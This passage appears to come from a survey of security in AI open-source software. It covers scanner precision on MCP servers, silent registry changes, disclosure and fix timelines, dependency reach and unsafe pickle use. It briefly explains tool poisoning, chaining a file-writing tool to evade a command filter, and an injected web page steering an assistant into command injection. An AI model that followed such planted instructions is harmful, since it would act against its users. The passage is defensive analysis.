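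Pattern scanners also miss flaws. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several scanners on a random sample of 100 MCP servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. They confirmed 27 of the 141 reports (19%) from Semgrep, a widely used pattern-based scanner. On the same servers, they confirmed 124 of the 150 reports (83%) from their own program, SCAN-MCP, which uses language models to trace how data moves through the code. Semgrep therefore missed most of the flaws that the researchers could demonstrate.

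Some of the missed flaws come from combining two tools that are harmless separately. For example, a server may offer one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as `rm`. An attacker can use the first to save a script containing `rm` and the second to run it, because the command that runs the script doesn't itself contain `rm`.

Language models don't solve the problem by themselves. When Zha and colleagues gave a model only the raw code, they could confirm just 51% of its reports. *Hunt Them All*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports that an AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws in a sweep of 19,000 servers. The company removed obvious hallucinations and passed a random 2,287 of the remaining reports to a different model, which accepted only 438, and a person still had to check those.

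### A census of the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned servers from the official MCP registry and measured the scanner's precision separately for each kind of flaw it found. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, one for each published version of a server. Kraishan downloaded all the records and fetched source code for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the others gave no usable GitHub address or pointed to a repository that GitHub could no longer find. The download covered at most 40 files per repository and left out tests and demonstrations.

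Kraishan's scanner used 31 patterns to detect eight kinds of flaw. It flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%) for at least one kind and 1,599 (11.1%) for a kind that Kraishan rated high severity. Most high-severity findings were unauthenticated network exposure, meaning that a server accepts requests over a network without checking who sent them. The usual cause is a one-line setting that makes the server listen on every network connection, lets it accept requests from any website, or turns authentication off.

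To find out how many reports were real, a person checked 414 rows of data. Of these, 294 were scanner findings, 42 for each of seven kinds of flaw. The eighth kind had no findings to check. The other 120 rows were files in which the scanner had found nothing.

| Kind of flaw | Severity | Share of servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
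| Command or code injection | High | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Passing on a caller's access token | High | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Over-broad permissions | Medium | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | Medium | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Fetching web addresses without checks | Medium | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | Low | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |

Precision was high for flaws visible in the text, such as a dependency listed without a version, but low for command injection, where the vulnerability depends on what happens to a value elsewhere in the program.

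Kraishan corrected each share by multiplying it by the precision:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{flagged servers}}{\text{scanned servers}} \times \text{precision}$$

The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers (9.57%) for network exposure. The labeller judged 30 of the 42 sampled findings to be real, a precision of 0.71. Multiplying the flag rate by this precision gives an estimate of about 6.8% of servers with real findings.

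The three corrected high-severity shares add up to about 7.6%, compared with the 11.1% that the scanner reported. Adding them is reasonable because few servers had more than one kind of flaw. The scanner was far less reliable on command injection than on network exposure, but exposure accounts for nearly three-quarters of the drop because many more servers had an exposure finding.

One person did all the labelling, so there is no way to know how often a second expert would have disagreed. The labeller counted doubtful cases as false alarms, which pushes the corrected figures down. The sample of 42 is also small. Kraishan gives a range of 5.4% to 7.9% for network exposure, but that range accounts only for sampling error and leaves out errors in the labeller's judgement.

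Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds, and they may be further below the true values than the paper suggests. The labeller found a real flaw in two (1.7%) of the 120 files that the scanner had passed. The average repository contributed 19 files, so even a low rate per file can add up to many missed flaws. If those 120 files were typical, the scanner missed flaws in roughly 4,100 files, compared with the 4,719 findings it reported. An estimate based on two files is very uncertain, but the results of Zha and colleagues also suggest that pattern scanners miss many flaws.

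The eighth kind of flaw was tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Security writers discuss it more than any other MCP attack. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) showed that it worked against several popular applications with mid-2025 models. Kraishan's scanner found no cases in 14,353 servers. Pattern matching can't catch well-disguised instructions, but crude poisoning is evidently very rare in the official registry.

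Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in other directories. Most were demonstrations, including one with "damn-vulnerable" in its name. Hasan and colleagues managed to run the relevant scanner on only 73 servers and reported possible poisoning in four of them (5.5%).

### Why published rates differ

Securin, a security company, reports that attackers can inject commands into 70% of the servers it scanned, or 1,770 repositories. Kraishan's figure for command injection, corrected for false alarms, is 0.18%, nearly 400 times lower. Even the uncorrected figure was only 1.06%, so false alarms explain only part of the gap. The two scanners must have counted very different things. Many MCP servers exist to run commands for their users, so a scanner that counts this ability as a flaw will report a very high rate.

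Secondary lists put such figures side by side, which makes the problem worse. Practical DevSecOps (2026), a training company, lists rates from 30% to 82% for different flaws in different companies' samples. It also says the 5.5% rate for tool poisoning came from a sample of 1,899 servers, when the sample was actually 73. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract by Hasan and colleagues mentions only the 1,899.

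The same abstract reports that 7.2% of servers had general vulnerabilities. That is 42 of the 583 servers that Hasan and colleagues scanned with SonarQube, a common code scanner. They had collected 1,899 servers but scanned only those with at least ten stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. They checked whether their grouping of the findings made sense, but they didn't measure how many of the findings were real.

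The 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues is close to Kraishan's 7.6% only by coincidence. Half of the servers that SonarQube flagged, or 3.6% of all the servers scanned, had credentials such as passwords or API keys written into their files. Kraishan's corrected figure for insecure secrets is 0.26%. Kraishan's total consists mainly of network exposure, which Hasan and colleagues found much less often.

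Li and Gao report 833 vulnerable servers in a collection of 67,057, but they looked for vulnerable code only in servers from four directories, and they could not extract tools from some of those. The rate of vulnerable servers ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in mcp.so. They used Semgrep and counted a match only if it fell inside a tool's code. When they checked 41 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand, 37 had a real flaw.

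Li and Gao's results give the scanner 90% precision, compared with the 19% that Zha and colleagues measured for the same scanner. Li and Gao restricted their analysis to tool code, which removed many irrelevant matches. They also used an easier test, counting a flaw as real if a tool's input reached a dangerous operation without any checks in between. Zha and colleagues had to make the attack work, and they counted a report as unconfirmed if they couldn't set up the server properly, for example because it needed an account they didn't have.

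| Study | Servers scanned | What the researchers counted | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583, each with ten or more stars | Any SonarQube vulnerability, uncorrected | 7.2% |
| Li and Gao | Servers with extractable tools in four directories | Semgrep matches inside a tool's code | 1.2% to 4.4% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the official registry | High-severity patterns | 11.1%, or 7.6% corrected |
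| Securin | About 2,500 | Command injection | 70% |

Source code is also a limited guide to what people run. A developer may add a login system in front of a server that has none in its code, or run a well-written server carelessly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the public internet, found no OAuth login on 91.8% of those it tested.

### Silent change

A user who checks a server before installing it relies on the server staying much the same afterwards. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the server's description or the place it sent users to changed but its identifiers stayed the same.

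Most of these silent changes are just editing. Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, and 36.4% of the multi-version servers had one. These descriptions are short blurbs, separate from the instructions a model receives for using each tool. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) explains that the registry limits the blurbs to 100 characters. By Kraishan's definition, a developer who corrects a typo in the blurb and publishes it under a new version number has made a silent change.

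A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) moved their endpoint, the web address where a remote server answers requests, to a different host. The same registry name then leads to a different machine, and the protocol gives existing users no warning. Their requests, which may contain private data, could go to a stranger. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, such as a change of hosting provider, but the registry's records look the same whether the owner moved the server or somebody else took it over.

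The registry also doesn't store the definitions of a server's tools, so it won't show when a developer changes what a tool does. When a server runs remotely, its operator can replace the code at any time without publishing a new version. Users of a remote server therefore can't protect themselves by pinning a version, as they could with a package downloaded from PyPI.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers and found that only 37.2% ask a person for approval before a tool runs. It also notes that MCP has no equivalent of a package manager to handle versions and trust.

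Kraishan's figures make servers in the registry seem to change more than they do. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that a user's checks at installation are typically out of date the same day, but this leaves out the servers that never changed. Developers also tend to notice mistakes just after they first publish something, when it probably has few users.

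Bharti, who runs a scanner for the registry, compared 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and found that three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. Over a 30-day period, 11.9% of servers changed their registry entry in any way, and 3.3% changed their description. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, where the odds are the share of servers with a finding divided by the share without one. For example, if 6% of the unchanged servers had a finding, about 16% of the changed ones would.

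The association is strong, but it doesn't show that silent changes cause flaws. A server that people reach over a network can move its endpoint and leave it unprotected, while a program that only exchanges text with an application on the same computer has no network endpoint. Larger projects may also publish more versions, and they contain more code for the scanner to match. Kraishan didn't adjust the ratio for these differences.

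The association isn't evidence of malice either, since most of the flaws are careless settings and most of the silent changes are new descriptions. Kraishan plausibly suggests that both come from loose working habits. If so, frequent silent changes could help researchers decide which servers to examine first.

### Abandoned servers

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected the listings of six MCP directories between July and September 2025 and found 16,950 distinct servers. It discarded 8,890 of these (52.4%), mostly because the repository was a placeholder, was an unchanged copy of another project, or had no working code. The 8,401 projects in its headline count are the remaining 8,060 servers plus 341 client programs.

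The automatic filter classified 93.5% of entries correctly in a manual check of 500. But it treated repositories with fewer than five source files as suspect, and a working thin wrapper can easily be that small. The filter may therefore have removed some genuine servers of the kind that critics worry about.

Zha and colleagues got a similar result with different rules in the spring and summer of 2025. They dropped 40% of 17,972 candidate projects because the project's link was invalid, it offered no tools, or they could not verify that it could start as an MCP server. Another 4% were duplicates.

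Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year. This can't be right, because the protocol was only ten months old when they finished collecting, so a repository untouched for a year could not have contained an MCP server. Their filter should also have removed such projects. Kraishan's census gives better evidence of abandonment. About 15% of its servers with a GitHub address pointed to a repository that was no longer available on GitHub, although the registry's oldest records were only eleven months old.

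A directory listing can become dangerous after a developer deletes the GitHub account it links to, because the account name becomes available to others after 90 days. An attacker can register the name, recreate the repository, and receive visitors from directories that still list the server. Li and Gao found 212 listings open to this attack. Another 304 belonged to developers who had renamed their accounts. GitHub redirects visitors to the new name, but stops if somebody else claims the old name and recreates the repository. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the listings in the four directories. Li and Gao did not report any actual attacks.

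Neglect is also common outside AI. Hasan and colleagues cite research in which more than 20% of open-source projects became inactive within a year and nearly half by the fourth year. MCP directories contain many hobby projects and rarely remove dead ones, so one would expect a high share of abandoned listings even if AI made no difference.

### Stars, size and age

Across the 14,353 scanned servers, Kraishan found no correlation between stars and the number of findings. This is a limited test of whether mature projects are more secure. Many people choose software by its stars because they assume more people have examined a popular project.

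In Kraishan's statistical model, the odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one of the same size and age with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, and doubling the number of files raised the odds by nearly 60% in the same model. The two effects largely cancel out when servers are compared by stars alone. Still, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had high-severity findings, compared with 11.1% overall.

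Kraishan also reports a peak of 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth and suggests that these servers were visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. But popularity can't explain a difference among the bottom four tenths, because half of all the servers had no stars and everything in those tenths was tied at zero.

Larger and older servers had more findings. Larger servers had more partly because more code gives the scanner more chances to find a match. Kraishan didn't report findings per line, so the larger servers could have more flaws in total but fewer per line.

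The age effect may have more to do with old habits. Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, an outdated communication method, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those that used its replacement. Developers who published early and never updated their servers seem to have kept the unsafe settings of the time. Archived servers also had about 50% higher odds of such a finding. However, the protocol was less than two years old, so Kraishan was mostly comparing very new servers with slightly older ones. The comparison therefore can't show how two decades of organised maintenance affect a project like Django.

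Hasan and colleagues provide the best evidence that good ownership helps. Their sample included 61 official servers, which companies maintain for their own products, and SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in them. It flagged 42 of the other 522, or 8%. If official servers had the same rate, the chance of finding none in 61 would be less than 1%. The companies may have reviewed this code more carefully, or just have more experienced programmers.

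Only five projects in the sample had more than five vulnerabilities each, and all five were established products whose developers had added MCP as a feature. One was higress, a network gateway from Alibaba. In these five, 85% of the vulnerabilities were in deployment configuration files, so a count of flaws in "MCP servers" includes flaws that have little to do with MCP.

### The missing scan of mature packages

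None of these researchers ran the same scanner on mature software. Hasan and colleagues instead compared their 7.2% figure for MCP servers with earlier studies, which found that 46% of Python packages had at least one security issue and 40% of npm packages depended on code with known vulnerabilities. By these figures, MCP servers look about six times safer than ordinary packages, while critics claim the opposite.

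These figures are not fairly comparable. The Python figure comes from a different scanner with different rules, and the npm figure covers flaws in a package's dependencies, while SonarQube scanned the servers' own code. The general open-source projects that Hasan and colleagues used as a baseline also had a median of 21,168 lines, about 23 times as many as the MCP servers, so they could easily contain more flaws per project even if their code were much better.

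A fair test would compare the MCP servers with small packages outside AI that do similar work, such as libraries that connect a program to a payment or messaging service. These packages should date from the same years as the servers and be about as long. Researchers could scan both groups with the same patterns, leaving out any that apply only to MCP. A third group of long-established packages would show how much difference age and organised governance make.

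Someone would also have to label a sample from every group by hand, because a scanner's precision may differ between groups. In a large mature project, the code that makes an operation safe is often in a different file from the operation. A pattern-based scanner may not connect the two, so it could raise more false alarms on mature software and make AI packages look better than they are. Kraishan has published the scanner's settings and labelling rules, so most of the remaining work is finding suitable packages and reading the results.

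## What vulnerability databases show about flaws and fixes

Vulnerability databases record flaws that somebody found, reported and usually got confirmed, whereas scanners report code that looks dangerous. The records are dated, so researchers can measure how long flaws stay hidden and how soon maintainers repair them. But the databases cover only packages that people have searched for flaws.

### The life of a flaw

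An invented example shows the stages that researchers measure:

| Stage | What happens | Date | Time since the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A developer publishes version 1.0, which contains a mistake | 5 January 2022 | |
| Discovered | A researcher reports the mistake privately | 1 March 2024 | 26 months |
| Fixed | The developer publishes a corrected version, 1.9 | 5 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
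| Disclosed | An advisory appears in a public database | 19 April 2024 | 2 weeks |
| Adopted | The developers of another program switch to 1.9 | 3 May 2024 | 2 weeks |

The "time to fix" is 27 months measured from when the flaw entered the package, five weeks from the researcher's report, and minus two weeks from disclosure, because the fix came first. Researchers have used all three starting points, so their figures can differ enormously even when the maintainers worked equally fast.

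Mature projects have a routine for handling reported vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024) describes the routine for CPython, the standard version of Python. The discoverer reports the problem privately to a security team at the Python Software Foundation, which decides whether it is a real vulnerability, coordinates the fix, and publishes an advisory.

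Fixing a flaw before disclosing it is normal and desirable, because an advisory without a fix mainly helps attackers. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) traced about 1,500 flaws in npm packages and found that 83.1% had a fix before the advisory was published, and that the median fix came 19 days before it. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to measuring repair times, which are meant to be counted from disclosure, because so many fixes come earlier.

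*X.js* (2026), a study of flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, found that the median gap between a patch and its advisory was 64 days in 2021 but has been one to five days since 2023. Studies covering different years can therefore find different delays even if the maintainers were equally careful.

Some fixes are silent, which *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) defines as having no public information linking them to a vulnerability. Users who see only "minor improvements" have little reason to update quickly.

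GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated how long each stage lasts between a flaw's introduction and its repair in general open source. A flaw typically went undetected for 218 weeks, more than nine-tenths of the total time. Fixing it took another 4.4 weeks, and an alert about the fix took ten more. Projects that applied the fix typically needed one week to do so.

The starting date is the least reliable part of such estimates. Researchers usually take it from the earliest version that an advisory lists as affected. GitHub acknowledged that the mistake often entered the code later, much closer to the time of the fix, but finding the exact change that introduced each of thousands of flaws is impractical.

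### Fifty-six months in hiding

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a delay that seems to support the critics directly. The researchers listed the 482 Python packages imported by 52 open-source language-model repositories, including StarCoder and Qwen. They collected 890 recorded flaws in those packages from a database run by the security company Snyk.

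Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version. An earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues found a median of 39 months across 1,396 flaws in about 700 Python packages. Liu and colleagues suggest that the packages behind language models often lack the community scrutiny that more mature Python packages receive.

They calculated the median with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for measuring how long patients survive:

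$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of flaws disclosed at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still undisclosed just before that age. $\hat{S}(t)$ estimates the share of flaws still undisclosed at age $t$, and the median is the age at which this share falls to one half. The method can account for a flaw that is still unfixed when a study ends, but not for one that nobody has found, because that flaw isn't in the database.

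A more basic problem with the comparison is that most of the flaws are not in new AI packages. The 482 packages include 94 modules of Python's standard library, such as `json` and `os`. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71%. Django is a standard example of mature open source, and Ansible, which first appeared in 2012, is a general tool for setting up servers. TensorFlow is an AI framework, but Google released it in November 2015, so it is old by the standards of the field.

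A flaw can't stay hidden in a package for longer than the package has existed, so the 56.2-month figure can't describe LiteLLM, vLLM, or any other package from the boom that followed ChatGPT. A package first released on the day ChatGPT came out will not be that old until August 2027.

Young packages will look good on this measure whatever their quality. If a package is two years old, every flaw found in it so far was hidden for two years at most. Flaws that take five years to find are not yet in the data.

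TensorFlow also affects the result because of how databases record affected versions. Of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, 200 were in TensorFlow. If an advisory lists every version before the fix as affected, a TensorFlow flaw disclosed that year counts as about five years old, even if a developer introduced it the previous month. Liu and colleagues found that the median vulnerable package had flaws in 87.5% of its versions, as one would expect if many advisories do this.

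Studies of general software disagree with each other by more than Liu and colleagues disagree with Alfadel:

| Study | Software | Typical time from first affected version to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alfadel and colleagues | About 700 Python packages | 39 months |
| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Open source, mainly npm and RubyGems | About 50 months |
| Liu and colleagues | Python packages used by 52 language-model repositories | 56.2 months |
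| Robinson and colleagues | npm packages | About 71 months |

The 56.2 months for language-model repositories is 17 months longer than the 39 months in the earlier Python study, but the three studies of general software span 32 months. A comparison with npm instead could have suggested that flaws in AI software become known sooner. The safest interpretation of the 56.2 months is that language-model code relies on old, widely used packages whose flaws often went unreported for years. The figure isn't evidence that new AI packages get less scrutiny.

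Repair figures from the same two studies, however, are better for language-model software. Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the 890 flaws Liu and colleagues studied before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and left 3.1% unfixed. In Alfadel's study, maintainers fixed 40.86% of the flaws after disclosure, taking a median of two months, according to *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026).

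This advantage is no more trustworthy than the 17-month disadvantage, because TensorFlow affects it too. By Liu and colleagues' percentages, maintainers fixed about 115 low-severity flaws after disclosure. TensorFlow 2.1.4 alone fixed 117 low-severity flaws, so that release may account for nearly half of all the late fixes in the study.

### Vulnerable versions in dependency files

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the repositories' dependency requirements allowed versions with known flaws. Of the 33 repositories with a file listing their dependencies, 25 (75.8%) had at least one requirement that did.

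A requirement can allow a vulnerable version without causing it to be installed. For example, `transformers>=4.28` counts against a repository because version 4.28.1 has known flaws, but a new installation will normally get a much newer version. The figures for pinned versions are more informative, and 19.8% of those were vulnerable. StarCoder's file, for example, pinned flawed versions of both transformers and tqdm, a progress-bar library.

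Many ordinary Python packages also allow dependency versions with known flaws. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) examined the dependencies of 378,573 PyPI packages. In 4,655 of them (1.2%), every allowed version of at least one dependency was vulnerable, so users couldn't install the package safely. Another 141,044 (37%) allowed both safe and vulnerable versions of a dependency.

The 37% for PyPI isn't directly comparable with the 75.8% for language-model repositories, because Mahon and colleagues checked for only 67 flaws, while Liu and colleagues checked for 890. The PyPI figure would probably have been much higher with the longer list. Nobody has run the same list against both groups, so we know that language-model repositories often accept vulnerable versions, but not whether they do so more often than other software.

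Liu and colleagues searched proposed changes in the 52 repositories for security-related words and read the matches. They found 100 merged changes that addressed real vulnerabilities, all from nine repositories (17.3%). Most of these changes were tiny, and 79 raised the version of a dependency.

Half of those updates came within 11 days of the release of a safe version, though the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day figure excludes the other 43 repositories, where the search found no such update. Some of their maintainers may have raised version numbers without mentioning security, which the search would have missed, so the share of repositories that updated is probably higher than 17.3%. But 11 days is far too optimistic as an estimate for language-model repositories in general.

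### How far one flaw can reach

A flaw in one package can affect every package built on top of it. Call these the package's affected set, and write $q \to p$ when package $q$ depends on package $p$. Then the affected set of $p$ is

$$A(p) = \{\, q \ne p : \text{there is a path } q \to \cdots \to p \,\}$$

Suppose there are five packages with these dependencies:

```
trainer → loader
server  → loader
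chatbot → server
chatbot → logger
```

Someone finds a flaw in `loader`. `trainer` and `server` depend on it directly, and `chatbot` depends on it through `server`, so $A(\text{loader})$ has three members. A flaw in `logger` or `server` would reach only `chatbot`, and a flaw in `trainer` or `chatbot` would reach no other package. If `chatbot` also started using `trainer`, `chatbot` would have two paths to `loader` but would still count once.

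Hu and colleagues made the same calculation for 180 known flaws on their map of 13,486 packages and 28,704 dependency links. CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in transformers, had 1,336 downstream packages, about a tenth of the map. OpenAI's client library, which thin wrappers like `shortform` import, had about 2,485 downstream packages.

Most flaws reached far fewer packages. Hu and colleagues grouped the affected packages into layers by their distance from the flaw. The second layer had an average of 142.1 packages and a median of five, while the third had an average of 237.8 and a median of 31. The averages are higher because a few flaws in central libraries reach hundreds of packages each. The averages also appear to exclude flaws that never reach the layer being measured, so 237.8 overstates how many third-layer packages a typical flaw affects.

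A flaw in transformers could conceivably affect 1,336 packages, but fewer are in danger. CVE-2023-6730, for example, is a deserialisation flaw, which lets an attacker's code run when a program loads a specially prepared file. A downstream package is exposed only if it uses a version of transformers older than 4.36.0, calls the faulty function, and lets an attacker supply the file. A package that uses transformers only to split text into tokens would probably be safe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is real only if downstream code calls the vulnerable function.

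The map also misses some exposure because it contains only published packages. A company's private chatbot may use transformers without appearing on PyPI or npm.

### Mostly familiar mistakes

If AI packages mainly had new kinds of flaws, inexperience with a new technology might explain them better than too little review. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, using 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They selected advisories by keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", then examined the 133 affected packages by hand. Eighty-four of the packages existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and these accounted for 226 advisories. Another 35 advisories concerned packages that had little to do with language models.

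GitHub labels advisories with categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of mistakes in software. The most common label was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming mistake specific to language models.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, which covers 529 flaws in 77 popular projects. They classed 81.5% as traditional. The largest group, with 121 flaws, was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name such as `../../passwords` to reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to stay in. They classed the other 18.5% as specific to language models, but many of these are known types of mistake that now occur in language-model software.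 For example, 28 involved unsafe deserialisation of model files, which Shifat and colleagues would count as a conventional weakness.

Reviewers have known about these mistakes for decades, so a competent second reader could catch many of them. This fits the claim that AI packages get too little review, but long-established software has had plenty of injection and path traversal flaws too, and neither team examined a comparison group.

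The standard categories also leave out how an attacker gets in. For example, an AI assistant might read web pages and have access to a tool that runs commands. An attacker hides instructions in a page, the model follows them and passes a malicious argument to the tool, and the tool inserts the argument into a command. The advisory will probably list this as command injection. The programmer can fix the tool from that description, but it could mislead a company that runs the tool on a private network and assumes outsiders can't reach it, because an attacker only needs to get instructions to the model.

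To capture this, Shifat and colleagues also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories using a list of ten risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Twenty advisories involved excessive agency, where the model had more power to act than it should have, and 18 involved prompt injection, the trick in the example above. More than a third of the sample had several labels.

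The most common label was "supply chain", with 44 advisories. This category includes ordinary flaws in tools and dependencies, so an advisory with this label doesn't necessarily involve a package hijacked by attackers. The category's most frequent CWE label was a form of command injection, followed by missing authentication. Developers usually introduce both kinds of flaw by accident.

### How soon AI packages get fixes

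Shifat and colleagues also recorded whether each flaw had a fix when they collected the data. Fixes existed for 132 of 162 flaws on PyPI and 78 of 96 on npm, so about 19% in each registry had none. Some of the advisories were only weeks old, and the packages' maintainers may have fixed those flaws since.

The closest comparison is *X.js*, in which only 6% of the Node.js advisories from 2026 lacked a recorded patch. Those advisories were recent too, so the difference between 19% and 6% is hard to explain by a lack of time. But *X.js* covers only flaws in which an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation, and a recorded patch is not quite the same as a fixed release. The share without a patch was also falling quickly, from 44% in 2021, so a year's difference between the samples could matter. With those reservations, the difference is the best sign in the advisory data that AI packages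 are less well maintained than others.

There is less data on how quickly maintainers fix flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tracked about 53 publicly reported flaws in MCP servers. Maintainers who fixed a flaw took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report to the corrected code. Flaws without a fix had been open for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. The 37.3-day average excludes these flaws and will rise if maintainers eventually fix them.

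This is close to the 4.4 weeks, or 31 days, that GitHub reported for general open source in 2020. It is much faster than the repairs recorded by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws and passes them to the companies responsible. *SoK* (2026) found that, in a sample of 1,417 of the programme's cases, the median time from report to fixed release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

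MCP maintainers haven't necessarily outperformed the software industry, though. The Zero Day Initiative gives companies 120 days before it publishes, so they have little reason to finish in 40, and they may have to test a fix across a large product. An MCP server is usually a small program, and the MCP study measured the time until the code was corrected, not until the fix was released. These numbers don't support the claim that AI packages get fixes later, but they are too few and too different from each other to refute it.

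A fix also protects only the people who install it. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 AI services on the public internet and found that 45.6% ran a version with a known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Maintainers can do little about users who don't update, so this delay reflects how people run AI software more than how its developers review it.

### Bounties and the number of advisories

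Counts of advisories depend heavily on who looks for flaws and why. The bounty site huntr supplied 148 of the 180 records in Hu and colleagues' study and 348 of the 529 (66%) in Wang and colleagues' study. The two studies aren't independent, because they share three authors and drew on some of the same databases. Wang and colleagues credited duplicates to huntr, so its share is somewhat too high in both. Even so, a large part of what researchers know about flaws in AI packages probably comes from people whom huntr paid to look for them.

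Bug bounties can reverse a safety ranking based on advisory counts. Suppose two packages each have ten flaws, and a bounty covers only the first package. After a year, the first might have eight advisories and the second might have one. The second would rank as safer, even though it still has nine flaws and the first may have only two left.

Organised searches also distort the figures for general software, because they can raise the number of published flaws without the packages having become more dangerous. Robinson and colleagues, for example, traced a sudden jump in published npm flaws around June 2018 to a batch that HackerOne, another bounty company, published over three weeks.

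OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, is the most extreme case. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 advisories published for it between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. By comparison, the 482 packages in Liu and colleagues' study had 890 flaws in their entire history. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined OpenClaw's first 470 advisories and found that they arrived in waves. The largest, of 247 advisories, came in March and early April, as the project's process for handling reports matured and more researchers joined in.

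OpenClaw evidently had many flaws, and closer review before release would surely have caught some of them. But the 602 advisories also reflect scrutiny of its code, which by spring had probably received more outside attention than the code of most packages with no advisories.

Security attention is very uneven across AI projects. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 repositories of tools for building and running AI systems. They searched for flaws disclosed in such software since January 2024 and found 251, all in 18 projects. Gateways show the same pattern. Hu and colleagues classed 3,165 packages on their map as gateways, more than in any other category, but all ten gateway flaws in Wang and colleagues' collection were in one project.

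Dong and colleagues used AI agents to test whether projects without advisories were really safer. The agents started with a disclosed flaw, worked out what made it exploitable, and looked for the same flaw in other projects' code that did the same job. They found more than 20 new vulnerabilities, and maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them by publication.

One of the starting points was a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting language models to new tasks. The program loaded adapters, small files that adjust a model, from a location supplied by the user without checking them, so an attacker could run code on the machine. The search found the same weakness in ms-swift, a similar tool, although its code was organised differently and passed the location through a command. Before the search, anyone comparing the two projects' advisories for this weakness would have judged ms-swift safer.

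## Flaws in AI tools that were already in use

Counting advisories obscures the differences between careless code, disputed designs and badly configured servers. Tracing individual flaws from the design decision to the attack makes those differences clear and shows which mistakes a code reviewer could have caught.

### One mistake in six projects

A program that sends a Python object to another machine must first serialise it, or turn it into bytes, which the receiving program turns back into an object. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which can handle almost any object because a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions chosen by whoever wrote the bytes, so a program that loads a stranger's pickle can run the stranger's code. JSON, a simpler format, holds only text, numbers, lists and similar values, so loading it doesn't run the sender's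 code.

A large model often runs across several processes or machines that exchange messages. Many inference servers send these messages with a networking library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This is fine between trusted processes on one machine but dangerous on a connection that outsiders can reach.

In 2024, researchers at a security company noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running its language models, used this function without checking who had sent the message. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how they then found nearly identical code in five other projects. By the time they published their findings in November 2025, four of the six had repaired it:

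| Project | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Checks messages using a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a safer format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete | |
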